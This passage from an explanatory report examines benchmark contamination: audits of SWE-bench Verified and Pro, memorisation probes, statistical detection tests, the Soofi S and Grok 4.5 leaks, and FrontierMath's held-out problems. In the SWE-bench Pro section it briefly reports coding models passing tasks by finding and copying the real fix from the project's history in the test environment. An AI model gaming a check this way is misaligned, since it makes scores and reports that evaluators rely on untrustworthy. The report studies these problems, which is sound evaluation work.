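In 49 of them, the hidden tests accept only one way of writing the repair. For example, the tests for a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. A correct repair that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the model sees only one. The remaining seven tasks have other faults.

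OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of them hard for o3, and found 82 faulty. That is 59.4% of the audited tasks, but The Decoder applied the figure to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, mainly on the basis of 40 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve.

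Faulty tasks are useful for detecting memory, because a model that has never seen the fix can only guess what an unfair test requires. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2" (it was 4.1). OpenAI traces this to Django's release notes, which any programmer might read.

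Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved 93.9% of the benchmark. That means it failed about 30 tasks in an average run, so it must have passed more than 50 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. Memorization is an obvious explanation, but a model that knows a project's naming conventions may also guess the right name, and OpenAI's reviewers may have wrongly judged some tasks impossible.

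### Fifteen turns of questioning

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task: the chat version of its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to get the other model to produce details of them. It could change the model's instructions, rephrase the question or write the opening words of the reply.

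After each turn, another model judged how much the reply revealed about the task beyond what GPT-5 had supplied, and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 used the earlier replies to decide what to ask next. When a rating was strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. OpenAI's staff then read the strong examples they planned to publish.

In one of these, Django searched its database even when someone tried to log in without a username. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task's code and most of the issue's title, "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", and asked for the full sentence and the fix. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the condition `if username is None or password is None`, followed by `return`. The gold patch adds the same two lines, though the hint mentioned neither the function nor the password.

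OpenAI calls this "the exact gold patch", which slightly overstates the match. GPT-5.2 put the two lines at the top of the function. In the real fix, they come after a step that looks for the username under a different label, which a site may need if people log in with an email address. With the check at the top, Django would fail to log in some of those people. GPT-5.2 described its patch as approximate, and a programmer who knew Django well could have written something similar from the hint.

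The Claude example is also weaker than it looks. Claude quoted, word for word, a comment and four lines of code that the repair deleted from the astronomy library Astropy. Those lines had been in Astropy's public code, so quoting them shows only that Claude had memorised the old version. GPT-5's question had also already revealed what the repair was meant to stop.

Gemini provided the clearest case. Given only the task's ID, it reproduced a change to how Django checks usernames, with the right symbols in two places and the right line numbers. It is hard to see how it could have done this without having seen the fix. But the ID includes the GitHub pull request number, so Gemini could have learned from GitHub which fix the ID refers to, without seeing the benchmark.

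### What the recall proves

OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. This is believable because the material is so public, but the audit doesn't show how much the models remember. OpenAI published one example for each model and didn't say how many tasks received a strong rating. It also did not report testing the probe on repairs newer than the models, which would have shown how often a good guess looks like memory. The closest check was a run of the same probe on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, which found rarer and milder cases and no complete patch.

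The audit is a poor basis for comparing the three companies. The questioner had the answer and could have leaked parts of it without the judge noticing. OpenAI left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and acknowledged that the three models it did test probably differed in ability. A more capable model can reconstruct a patch from a smaller hint, which looks like better memory. OpenAI also selected the examples, and it competes with Anthropic and Google.

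Researchers who don't sell models have since found similar results. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts question the models. A model first saw a task's code and a few facts about the issue. The experts revealed more in each round and checked the model's answers for correct details they had not yet given it. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

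The lower figure is better evidence of memorisation, because the higher one includes tasks for which a model could name only the right file or function, and a model can often guess a file from how programmers usually organise projects. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave the right file path up to 76% of the time on the benchmark, but also up to 53% of the time for files outside it.

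To test whether remembering answers affects scores, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the projects. They consistently renamed files and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, mostly because of the new names. They also tested one model, GPT-5.4-mini, on 110 tasks newer than the model, and the disguise made no difference to its score.

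This last result is only weak reassurance, because GPT-5.4-mini solved just 19 of the 110 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by about a quarter. A similar drop here would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The drop on the older tasks also need not come from remembered answers, since someone who knows Django would also be slower if every name in it changed. In one task that Chen, Yang and colleagues describe, the disguise raised the number of steps from 37 to 217, and the model still arrived at the same patch.

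A developer can also check its own model's answers for memorisation. Anthropic had a Claude model compare patches by Mythos Preview and older Claude models with the gold patches, and estimate the probability that each was memorised. Anthropic found signs of memorisation in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13 points on Verified and 24 on Pro, and removing the most suspicious 8–15% of tasks cut its lead by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement.

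The comparison is good evidence that copying explains little of the lead, but a model can use memory without copying. If it remembers the name `edit_only`, for example, it can write the rest of the repair itself, and the patch will not look copied. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces another set of coding tasks, reports little resemblance between successful patches and the originals, but notes that this does not rule out memorisation.

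None of this is evidence that developers targeted the benchmark, because any company that wants a good coding model will train it on Django, and the model will then memorize some of the answers whether or not the company cares about the benchmark. A memory probe would also fail to detect a company that had trained its model on practice repairs from other projects.

### A replacement that lasted less than five months

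The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have had a strategic reason to retire SWE-bench Verified, because a contaminated test can make rivals look better, especially those with open models. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its models were scoring well at the time. AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a list of published scores, has GPT-5.2 at 55.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 52%.

But the audit also embarrassed OpenAI, which had built SWE-bench Verified and whose own model's reasoning was among the evidence. Anyone can look up the faulty tests, and Chen, Yang and colleagues independently found recall. Self-interest may have influenced when OpenAI published and what it recommended, but it gives little reason to doubt the main finding.

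SWE-bench Pro comes from Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, and the repairs are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher score, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher examined them and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose description specifies one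 space while the hidden test requires two.

The timing again suited OpenAI. It released GPT-5.6 Sol the day after the audit, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. The new model scored 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80% for Fable 5. Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.6*, thought this might help explain the timing of the audit.

But others had complained earlier. In May the start-up Datacurve found that the benchmark's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions in a sample and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark, so it had an interest too. In June Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied fixes from a project's history.

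### What a rise of 57 points can tell us

The score more than tripled in eight months. Some companies may have trained for the test, but the rise has several other possible causes, and the published scores are not enough to tell them apart.

Scores depend partly on the software around the model, which lets it open files and run commands. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), found that OpenAI's models scored 4 to 25 points higher with OpenAI's own software than with a plain command line. The choice of software can also reverse a ranking. In the companies' own figures, GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6, 57.7% to 53.4%. When CAIS ran both with the plain command line, Opus won, 56.7% to 50.5%.

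Models could also find the actual fix in the test environment, because the original setup included the project's later history. In Datacurve's sample, about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes came from finding the fix this way.

Memorization probably contributed as well. The human engineers found about 180 broken tasks, not counting those whose main fault was overly lenient tests, and most of the 180 should be hard to pass honestly. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it must pass at least 36 of those 180. As with SWE-bench Verified, some of these passes could be due to good guesses or to strict reviewers who marked workable tasks as broken.

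Models also got better at programming. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview improved on internal tests that are not in any training data. But *How good is Mythos?* places the model about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, compared with a month or two on many other benchmarks, and mentions memorisation as a concern. Targeting the benchmark would produce the same pattern, as would a particular talent for long repairs.

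Scores on newer benchmarks don't settle whether models have memorised the answers to older ones. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested models on 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for the benchmark, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%. Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, but Pigott selected tasks that current models found difficult, so a lower score was to be expected.

More detailed reporting would at least narrow the possibilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said in a footnote that its screens had flagged some tasks as possibly memorised and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held without them. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that Anthropic still published the full score of 64.3% and did not say which tasks it had flagged. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish audit results, the hidden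 requirements in its tests, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. Readers could then see how much of a lead depends on doubtful tasks. To learn whether a company had trained for the benchmark, they would also need to know what practice tasks it had built.

### Statistical tests for memorised data

Asking a model what it remembers depends on finding the right question. Statistical tests instead use the probabilities that a model gives to words. For a text of n words, the usual measure is the average

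(1/n) × Σ log p(word t | all earlier words),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word before seeing it. If a model gives each word of a ten-word sentence a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of 35%. At 0.5 per word, it has a probability of 0.1%.

A high probability alone doesn't show that a model has memorised a text, because some sentences are easy to predict. *LogitTrace* (2025) therefore defines a text as memorised if the model gives it a high probability that is also clearly higher than the probability of plausible alternatives. An evaluator might compare a benchmark question with several rewordings of it, but this requires the model's probability for every word in text the evaluator supplies. *Cross-Context Verification* notes that most models available only through a company's online service don't provide these probabilities.

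Even with full access, the results are unreliable for a single question. A model usually sees each text only once among trillions of words, which leaves a faint trace. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that this makes most older methods ineffective. It proposes showing the model a few other items from the same benchmark and measuring how its confidence changes, because examples should help less if the model already knows the benchmark.

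Another remedy is to pool the faint signals from many questions and compare them with the signals from questions the model has certainly not seen. The two groups must be alike in every other way. If the unseen questions are newer or in a different style, the model may find them less probable for that reason alone. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) identifies such differences, along with scale, as reasons these audits fail. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detection methods, addresses the same problem by controlling for confounding factors.

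Testing the order of the questions avoids the need for a matching set. In many benchmarks the order is arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign every order about the same probability. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) compares the probability of the published order with that of random shuffles. By luck, the published order would be more probable than all of 999 shuffles only once in 1,000 tests. The method worked on a model with 1.4 billion parameters and on files that appeared only a few times in its training data. It requires the model's word probabilities, but not its weights or training data.

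The 2023 paper found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models, while *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the test to other benchmarks, flagged all but one of the open models it examined. A positive result on SWE-bench would be more informative than anything in OpenAI's audit. It would show that the benchmark file itself had been in the training data, because the order of the tasks exists only in that file and not in Django's code. But the test would miss a model whose developer had shuffled the tasks before training, or one that had learned the answers from GitHub.

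For closed models, outsiders must rely on the answers alone. *Cross-Context Verification* poses the same problem in separate sessions and treats identical solutions as a sign that the model has memorized the answer, on the theory that real reasoning would vary from one session to the next. But many SWE-bench repairs are only a few lines long, and a model may write the same lines every time because they are the natural fix.

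Tests for exact wording can also miss memorized text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced a question word for word, but it could partly reconstruct many. If developers train their models not to repeat text verbatim, for instance to avoid copyright claims, these tests will miss even more.

A developer can search its own training data, so it needs none of these methods. Anthropic searched its data for CharXiv Reasoning, a test about scientific charts, and disclosed that it found most of the questions and answers it looked for. It then altered 100 of the questions, found that Mythos Preview scored higher on the new versions than on the originals, and concluded that the leak had made little difference. For MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text, it found many of the images in its data but could not easily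 write equivalent new questions, so it did not report the score.

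## Soofi S and Grok 4.5: contamination found in open data and admitted in a footnote

When a developer publishes its training data, anyone can run the kind of search that Anthropic ran on its own data. In July 2026 such a search found reworded questions from the science test GPQA Diamond in the training data for Soofi S, a German open model. Earlier that month, the software company Cursor had admitted a leak in a footnote to its launch announcement for the model Grok 4.5. Outsiders could hardly have found that leak, because both the leaked material and the affected test were private. The developers described both leaks as accidents, but each happened during something they had done on purpose.

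### How a science test got into Soofi S

A consortium of German research institutes and companies built Soofi S with funding from the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy. The developers used the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged, so any difference between the two models' scores should come mainly from their training data. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported on 13 July that Soofi S had the highest average scores of any fully open model in English and German. It also beat Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. The consortium was looking for industrial partners at the time, which gave it good reason to want such results.

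Shortly after the release, members of the AI community examined the published data and found reworded GPQA questions, including some from GPQA Diamond. By 24 July the consortium had confirmed the leak and published a revised report.

The revised version of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* traces the leak to a dataset called QA-base. The developers meant it to hold reworded questions, in English and German, from the official training splits of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training split, and all its questions are in a single file, which Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, labels "train" by default. The consortium's software chose files by that label, so the test questions went into QA-base, reworded and machine-translated like the rest.

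After the discovery, the developers checked every part of QA-base and found that the same mistake had added three more benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. They had never reported a score on any of these, which is the best evidence that the leak was an accident. Developers trying to cheat would gain nothing from including tests whose results they don't report, and they would be unlikely to publish the data.

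### What the leak was worth

The leaked questions entered in the second phase of pretraining, when developers switch to their best data and make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights. During that phase, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or 22 more correct answers out of 198. The developers were tracking the score and saw nothing unusual, because it rose steadily, without a jump when the leaked questions came in. Other scores rose too, by 9.0 points on the science and technology part of MMLU and 18.3 on HumanEval, a programming test. The developers concluded that a small amount of reworded test material raises a score slowly, so the increase looks the same as real learning.

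They might have learned more by comparing Soofi S with Nemotron on several tests. Soofi S led by 1.1 points on the same part of MMLU and by 1.2 on ARC-Challenge, another science test, and it trailed by 0.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its 9.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond looks odd next to these results. That lead would have been a reason to search the data, but not proof of a leak, because Soofi S also led by 15 points on a set of English competition mathematics that was not among the four leaked benchmarks.

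The consortium could measure the effect exactly only by repeating the second phase, about 6.6 trillion tokens of training, without the leaked questions. Earlier experiments are a poor guide to the size of the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues saw almost no gain from ten copies of a test, but their largest model was about a hundredth the size of Soofi S, and the copies were not concentrated near the end of training.

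The consortium withdrew its GPQA scores, along with a group of held-out tests that had included GPQA, and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison. The ranking stayed the same. Soofi S now leads Nemotron by 0.6 points in English and 4.6 in German, and it leads Olmo 3, the next-best fully open model in English, by 1.5. Its English average rose from 70.1 to 77.3 only because the selection of tests changed, so the two figures can't be compared.

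Nicolas Flores Herr of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, a member of the consortium, presented the affair as evidence that openness works, and he is right as far as detection goes. The Decoder also reports that Ellamind, one of the partner companies, confirmed the results with test questions it had kept private. This is somewhat reassuring, but Ellamind's staff helped build the model, so it was not a third-party evaluation.

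### The part that was deliberate

If the software had worked as intended, QA-base would still have contained reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. According to The Decoder, these were meant to teach the model the format of the tests. This practice targets benchmarks without contamination, and it is common. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* compares QA-base with similar material in the training data of Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3. QA-base makes up only about 0.05% of the second phase, but that is 3.3 billion tokens, which would be 33 million questions at 100 tokens each, counting any repeats.

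The accident drew attention to a practice that also makes the model's other scores harder to interpret. The consortium credits its German-focused data for Soofi S's lead over Nemotron in German. On HellaSwag, the test of common sense, Soofi S trails Nemotron by 1.3 points in English but leads by 7.4 in the German version. Either a better understanding of German or practice with the same kind of question in German would produce this pattern, and more than half of QA-base is in German. Soofi S leads by only 1.5 points on INCLUDE-DE, which tests regional knowledge with questions from sources such as German driving-licence exams. Giving both models the same German practice before testing them, as in tune-before-test, would help separate the two explanations.

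Soofi S's programming results are similarly puzzling. Among the nine models the consortium compares in detail, it comes first on HumanEval and MBPP, two old and widely used tests, but fourth on LBPP, a newer test whose designers took precautions against contamination. The developers list the LBPP result among the model's main weaknesses. Familiarity with the old tests could explain the difference in rank, but LBPP may require skills that Soofi S lacks, and the models in second and third place are only about a point ahead of it.

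### Why matching words misses a reworded question

The consortium now checks each dataset against a list of what each part is for, based on the dataset's original publication, instead of relying on file labels. It now also searches the final training data for n-grams from all the tests it uses.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. To decontaminate training data this way, a developer splits each test question into all its n-grams and removes any training document that contains one of them, or more than a chosen share of them. A question of N words has

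N − n + 1

n-grams. Take the question "Nadia buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 4 pencils to each of her 5 cousins. How many pencils does she have left?" It has 24 words and therefore 17 runs of eight words. A copy on a homework forum contains all 17. If someone changes "cousins" to "nephews", eight of the runs no longer match, but the other nine do, and the filter still catches the copy.

The reworded version reads, "Omar has three cartons, each with a dozen eggs, and hands four eggs to each of five neighbours; how many remain?" The longest run of words it shares with the original is "to each of", so a filter that looks for eight-word runs, or even four-word runs, misses it. A filter that looks for three-word runs would catch it but would also delete every other document that contains "to each of". Even seven-word runs can cause false alarms, because a quite different problem may also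 end with "How many pencils does she have left?" Developers therefore need fairly long runs to avoid deleting unrelated text, but filters that use them miss rewordings. They would also miss a German translation of Nadia's question.

The questions that leaked into Soofi S were reworded, and half of the contamination was in German, so the new n-gram search would probably have missed most of them. The check on what each file contains is the safeguard that addresses the cause. An n-gram search could still help if the developers ran it on the source questions before rewording them, while GPQA's wording was intact.

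Some developers instead search by meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts and that are similar for texts with similar meanings. This can catch some rewordings, but the published filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried missed most equivalent questions. A filter strict enough to remove them all would also remove a lot of ordinary practice material.

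### Training data that only resembles the test

Filters of this kind are designed to catch copies of test questions, but training on similar questions might also inflate scores. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models of several sizes, some on the test questions themselves and others on synthetic questions that resembled a benchmark without containing it. The paper compared how much each kind of training inflated the score.

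Their measure, the Inflation Score, requires a second set of questions that demand the same ability and that the training data does not imitate. In symbols,

Inflation = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀),

where B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on the second set. The subscript 1 marks the model with the extra training data, and 0 marks the same model without it. Suppose a model scores 50% on the benchmark and 48% on the second set, and extra training raises these to 70% and 55%. The benchmark gained 20 points, but seven of those also appear on the second set. The Inflation Score is 15 − 2 = 13 points. Subtracting the original gap removes any difference in difficulty between the sets, as in the *CoEval* calculation described earlier.

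Broad practice that helps equally on both sets produces no inflation by this measure, so teaching a model arithmetic does not count against a developer. But Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on synthetic data close to a benchmark can inflate its score as much as training on the test questions. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it removed every copy of a test from its data, and still publish a score as misleading as if it had trained on the test.

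To test what the models had learned, the researchers also rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting. The problem about Nadia's pencils might become "A plant receives 3 crates of 12 valves and sends 4 valves to each of 5 assembly lines. How many valves remain?" The steps and the answer, 16, are the same. Models trained on the benchmark-like data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which suggests they learned shortcuts tied to the style of GSM8K.

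This is a problem for the defence that compares such training to a runner training at altitude. Altitude training helps in any race at altitude, but these models lost much of their advantage when the questions were about valves instead of pencils. The defence may still hold for more varied practice, because the result depends on how closely the synthetic data imitates the benchmark.

Thankaraj and colleagues detected this kind of training more successfully when they compared gradients instead of embeddings. A gradient describes how a training example would change the model's weights. If a practice question and a benchmark question would change the weights in nearly the same way, learning one helps with the other, however different they look. The method still makes mistakes. It also requires the training data and the model's weights, so a developer can use it but an outsider with only chat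 access can't.

They also examined 46 models with public weights and saw patterns like those in their experiments. This suggests that benchmark-like training data affects real models. The cause is harder to establish than in an experiment, though, because most developers who publish weights keep their training data private.

### Grok 4.5 and the missing benchmark

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. It was SpaceXAI's first model since the acquisition of Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the two companies had trained it together. Cursor also sold access to the model and scored it on CursorBench, a benchmark for coding models that Cursor runs and whose leaderboard it publishes.

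Epoch AI describes CursorBench as an internal suite of deliberately ambiguous, mostly multi-file tasks from real Cursor sessions. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), Cursor researcher Sasha Rush has explained that the company's engineers record requests they made to a model and use the code changes they later submitted as the answers. The tasks come from private code that a web crawl cannot reach, which protects the test against most developers but not against one that trains on Cursor's own files.

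Cursor wrote in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the model's training data and given it an advantage on CursorBench. It called the exact impact "unclear". Cursor had removed the snapshot from the data for future models and was preparing a larger update of the benchmark. For these reasons, it left CursorBench out of the announcement.

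How much the snapshot could help Grok 4.5 depends on when it was taken, which Cursor did not disclose. If an engineer fixed a bug in May and the fix became a task, a June snapshot would contain the answer. An April snapshot would contain only the faulty code, and training on it would make the model familiar with the project, much as other models are familiar with Django. Cursor could estimate the effect by scoring Grok 4.5 separately on tasks whose fixes came before and after the snapshot, and publish both scores.

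Cursor left the affected scores out of its launch post but published them, with a caveat, on its leaderboard. The newsletter handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, reported that Cursor had removed them from the launch, and razomua.media's *Grok 4.5 Released with Acknowledged Benchmark Contamination* also describes a company removing its own benchmark from a presentation. By 12 July, a caption on Cursor's product page listed CursorBench among the model's results. By the end of the month, Cursor's leaderboard showed three scores for Grok 4.5, the best of which, 66.7%, ranked seventh of 53 entries. An asterisk linked to a note that repeated the warning.

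The asterisk is easy to overlook, and a customer who missed the note would have thought Grok 4.5 offered the same quality as Anthropic's Opus 5 for less than half the price. Both models scored 66.7%, with Opus 5 at its "high" setting, but Grok 4.5 cost an average of $1.51 per task and Opus 5 cost $3.91.

Results on other benchmarks don't show how much of Grok 4.5's CursorBench score came from the leak. On CursorBench, Grok 4.5 beat the older Opus 4.8's best result by 4.4 points. On SWE-bench Pro, it trailed Opus 4.8 by 4.5 points, according to figures handyai collected. The difference could reflect a boost from the snapshot, but Grok 4.5 also led by 4.4 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line and for which Cursor disclosed no leak.

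A model trained with Cursor can also do well on CursorBench for a legitimate reason. The companies deliberately trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of data from Cursor, including records of how programmers work with its AI tools. Because CursorBench takes its tasks from Cursor sessions, this is training on the test task. Deleting the snapshot does not remove that advantage. This training may well be useful to people who write code in Cursor, but it makes the score less informative for comparing models for use elsewhere.

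handyai's author believed that the leak was an accident and gave Cursor credit for disclosing it, which he thought better than the industry's usual silence. He was also scathing. The disclosure was in a footnote, SpaceXAI had published no model card (a document that describes a model's tests and limits), and on the coding benchmark DeepSWE the model scored 62% in the provider's own run but 53% in a neutral one. He concluded that the launch had lost the benefit of the doubt for every chart in it.

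That last step goes too far, because a leak of Cursor's code would not obviously affect a test of office work, for example. He also wrote that the training data had "memorized the answers". Cursor had not said this, and whether it is true depends on the snapshot's date. The complaint about the footnote is fairer. Cursor told readers on the day of the launch which test was affected and in which direction, but it left out the details they would need to judge the size of the effect.

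Cursor has since rebuilt the benchmark around longer tasks. Grok 4.5 no longer appears on Cursor's leaderboard as of 1 December 2026. Its successor, Grok 4.7, scores 48.6% and ranks 22nd of 53 entries, while the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, scores 65.4%. Cursor is evidently willing to publish a ranking that its own models don't lead. These results can't show how much the snapshot helped Grok 4.5, because both the model and the tasks have changed.

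### Who gets caught

Outsiders could find the leak in Soofi S because the consortium had published QA-base, and they could find the ZebraLogic questions in Olmo 3's data because that data was public too. The number of known cases depends as much on how easily outsiders can discover a leak as on how many leaks there are, so it can make open developers look more careless than closed ones even if they aren't.

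In a hypothetical group of 20 open developers and 20 closed ones, half of each have let a benchmark into their training data. If outsiders discover eight in ten leaks among the open developers and one in ten among the closed, the public will hear of eight open cases and one closed case, even though leaks are equally common in both groups. If all 20 closed developers had leaks, the public would still hear of only two. A short list of known cases at closed companies is therefore compatible with almost any true rate.

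The true rate among closed developers could be lower than among open ones, since large companies can afford more staff to clean their data. It could also be higher, because they have more money at stake and less fear of exposure. Memory probes like OpenAI's give outsiders some chance of catching a closed developer, but they work best on text that a model can recite, and training on reworded practice questions leaves little such text. Laws that require summaries of training data, covered in a later section, may reduce the difference in how much outsiders can see of open and closed developers' data.

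Grok 4.5 is a closed model, and its leak became public only because Cursor chose to report it. Voluntary reports introduce another bias, since a company has little to lose by admitting an accident and much less reason to admit that it deliberately trained for a test. The known cases therefore probably include too many open developers and too many accidents. To find out how common accidental or deliberate training on tests is among closed developers, someone would have to choose a sample of them in advance and search their training data.

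## FrontierMath and ARC-AGI: keeping the questions private

Searching training data for test questions requires access to the data. A held-out set makes the search less important, because a developer cannot train on questions it has never had. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* describes the usual method, which is to publish some of the tasks, keep the rest private and compare a model's scores on the two parts.

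As in the comparison of GSM8K with GSM1k, a model may have memorised answers if it scores higher on the public tasks than on the held-out ones and a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. Training on thousands of similar tasks would raise both scores and so leave no such gap. A held-out set therefore protects a benchmark much better against contamination than against targeting.

FrontierMath and ARC-AGI are two of the best-known benchmarks with private questions. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced record scores on both for its new model o3, and people soon argued about what the company had been able to practise on.

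### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems from Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, and the hardest take days. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, it kept the problems unpublished, and many people assumed that no AI company had them. A month later, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them.

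OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except for 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

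The public learned this in stages. Before the November announcement, Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to name it, and OpenAI agreed shortly before announcing o3. Epoch then thanked OpenAI in its paper for "support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention that the company owned the problems and could see them. Epoch explained this only in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained about the secrecy.

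Many of the mathematicians hadn't known either. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email in case the questions leaked. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the post that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who was paying or that OpenAI had access. Epoch later said the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, which is compatible with Besiroglu's account because Epoch could have done so without naming the company. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some mathematicians this but not systematically, and called that a mistake.

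Besiroglu said Epoch had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Several readers urged him to get this in writing. Others pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by scoring many experimental versions of a model and continuing with whichever does best. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, confirmed that having the problems had let OpenAI score o3 itself. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1 "at all", but outsiders cannot check this.

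The held-out problems could not settle the matter at the time because they weren't ready. Besiroglu wrote as though the set already existed, but Glazer said that Epoch was still developing it, and Epoch wrote in its statement that it was "finalizing" the set. Glazer personally believed OpenAI's score, but said that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

### Scores on shared and held-out problems

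Epoch later added a harder group of problems, Tier 4, to the original Tiers 1–3. Its most detailed published comparison is for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model it tested before release. The figures below come from Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Problems | What OpenAI had | Solved by GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, shared (237) | Questions and solutions | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out (53) | Questions only | 42% |
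| Tier 4, shared (28) | Questions and solutions | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out (20) | Neither | 55% |

In Tiers 1–3, the model did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, as one would expect if it had trained on them. But chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in five. In Tier 4, the model did better on the held-out problems, and by a larger margin. Epoch says neither difference is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also did better on the held-out part of Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

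These results make a large leak unlikely, but a small one could easily go undetected. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, a gap would have to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant. OpenAI also had the questions for those 53 and could have paid mathematicians to solve them, so only Tier 4 includes problems that OpenAI had no access to. Epoch could use the same data to check whether the held-out problems are simply harder or easier, by comparing how models from Anthropic or Google do on the two groups.

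OpenAI is the only developer with access to the shared problems, but access was not necessary for a high score. In June 2026, after Epoch had corrected the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### Practising for ARC-AGI

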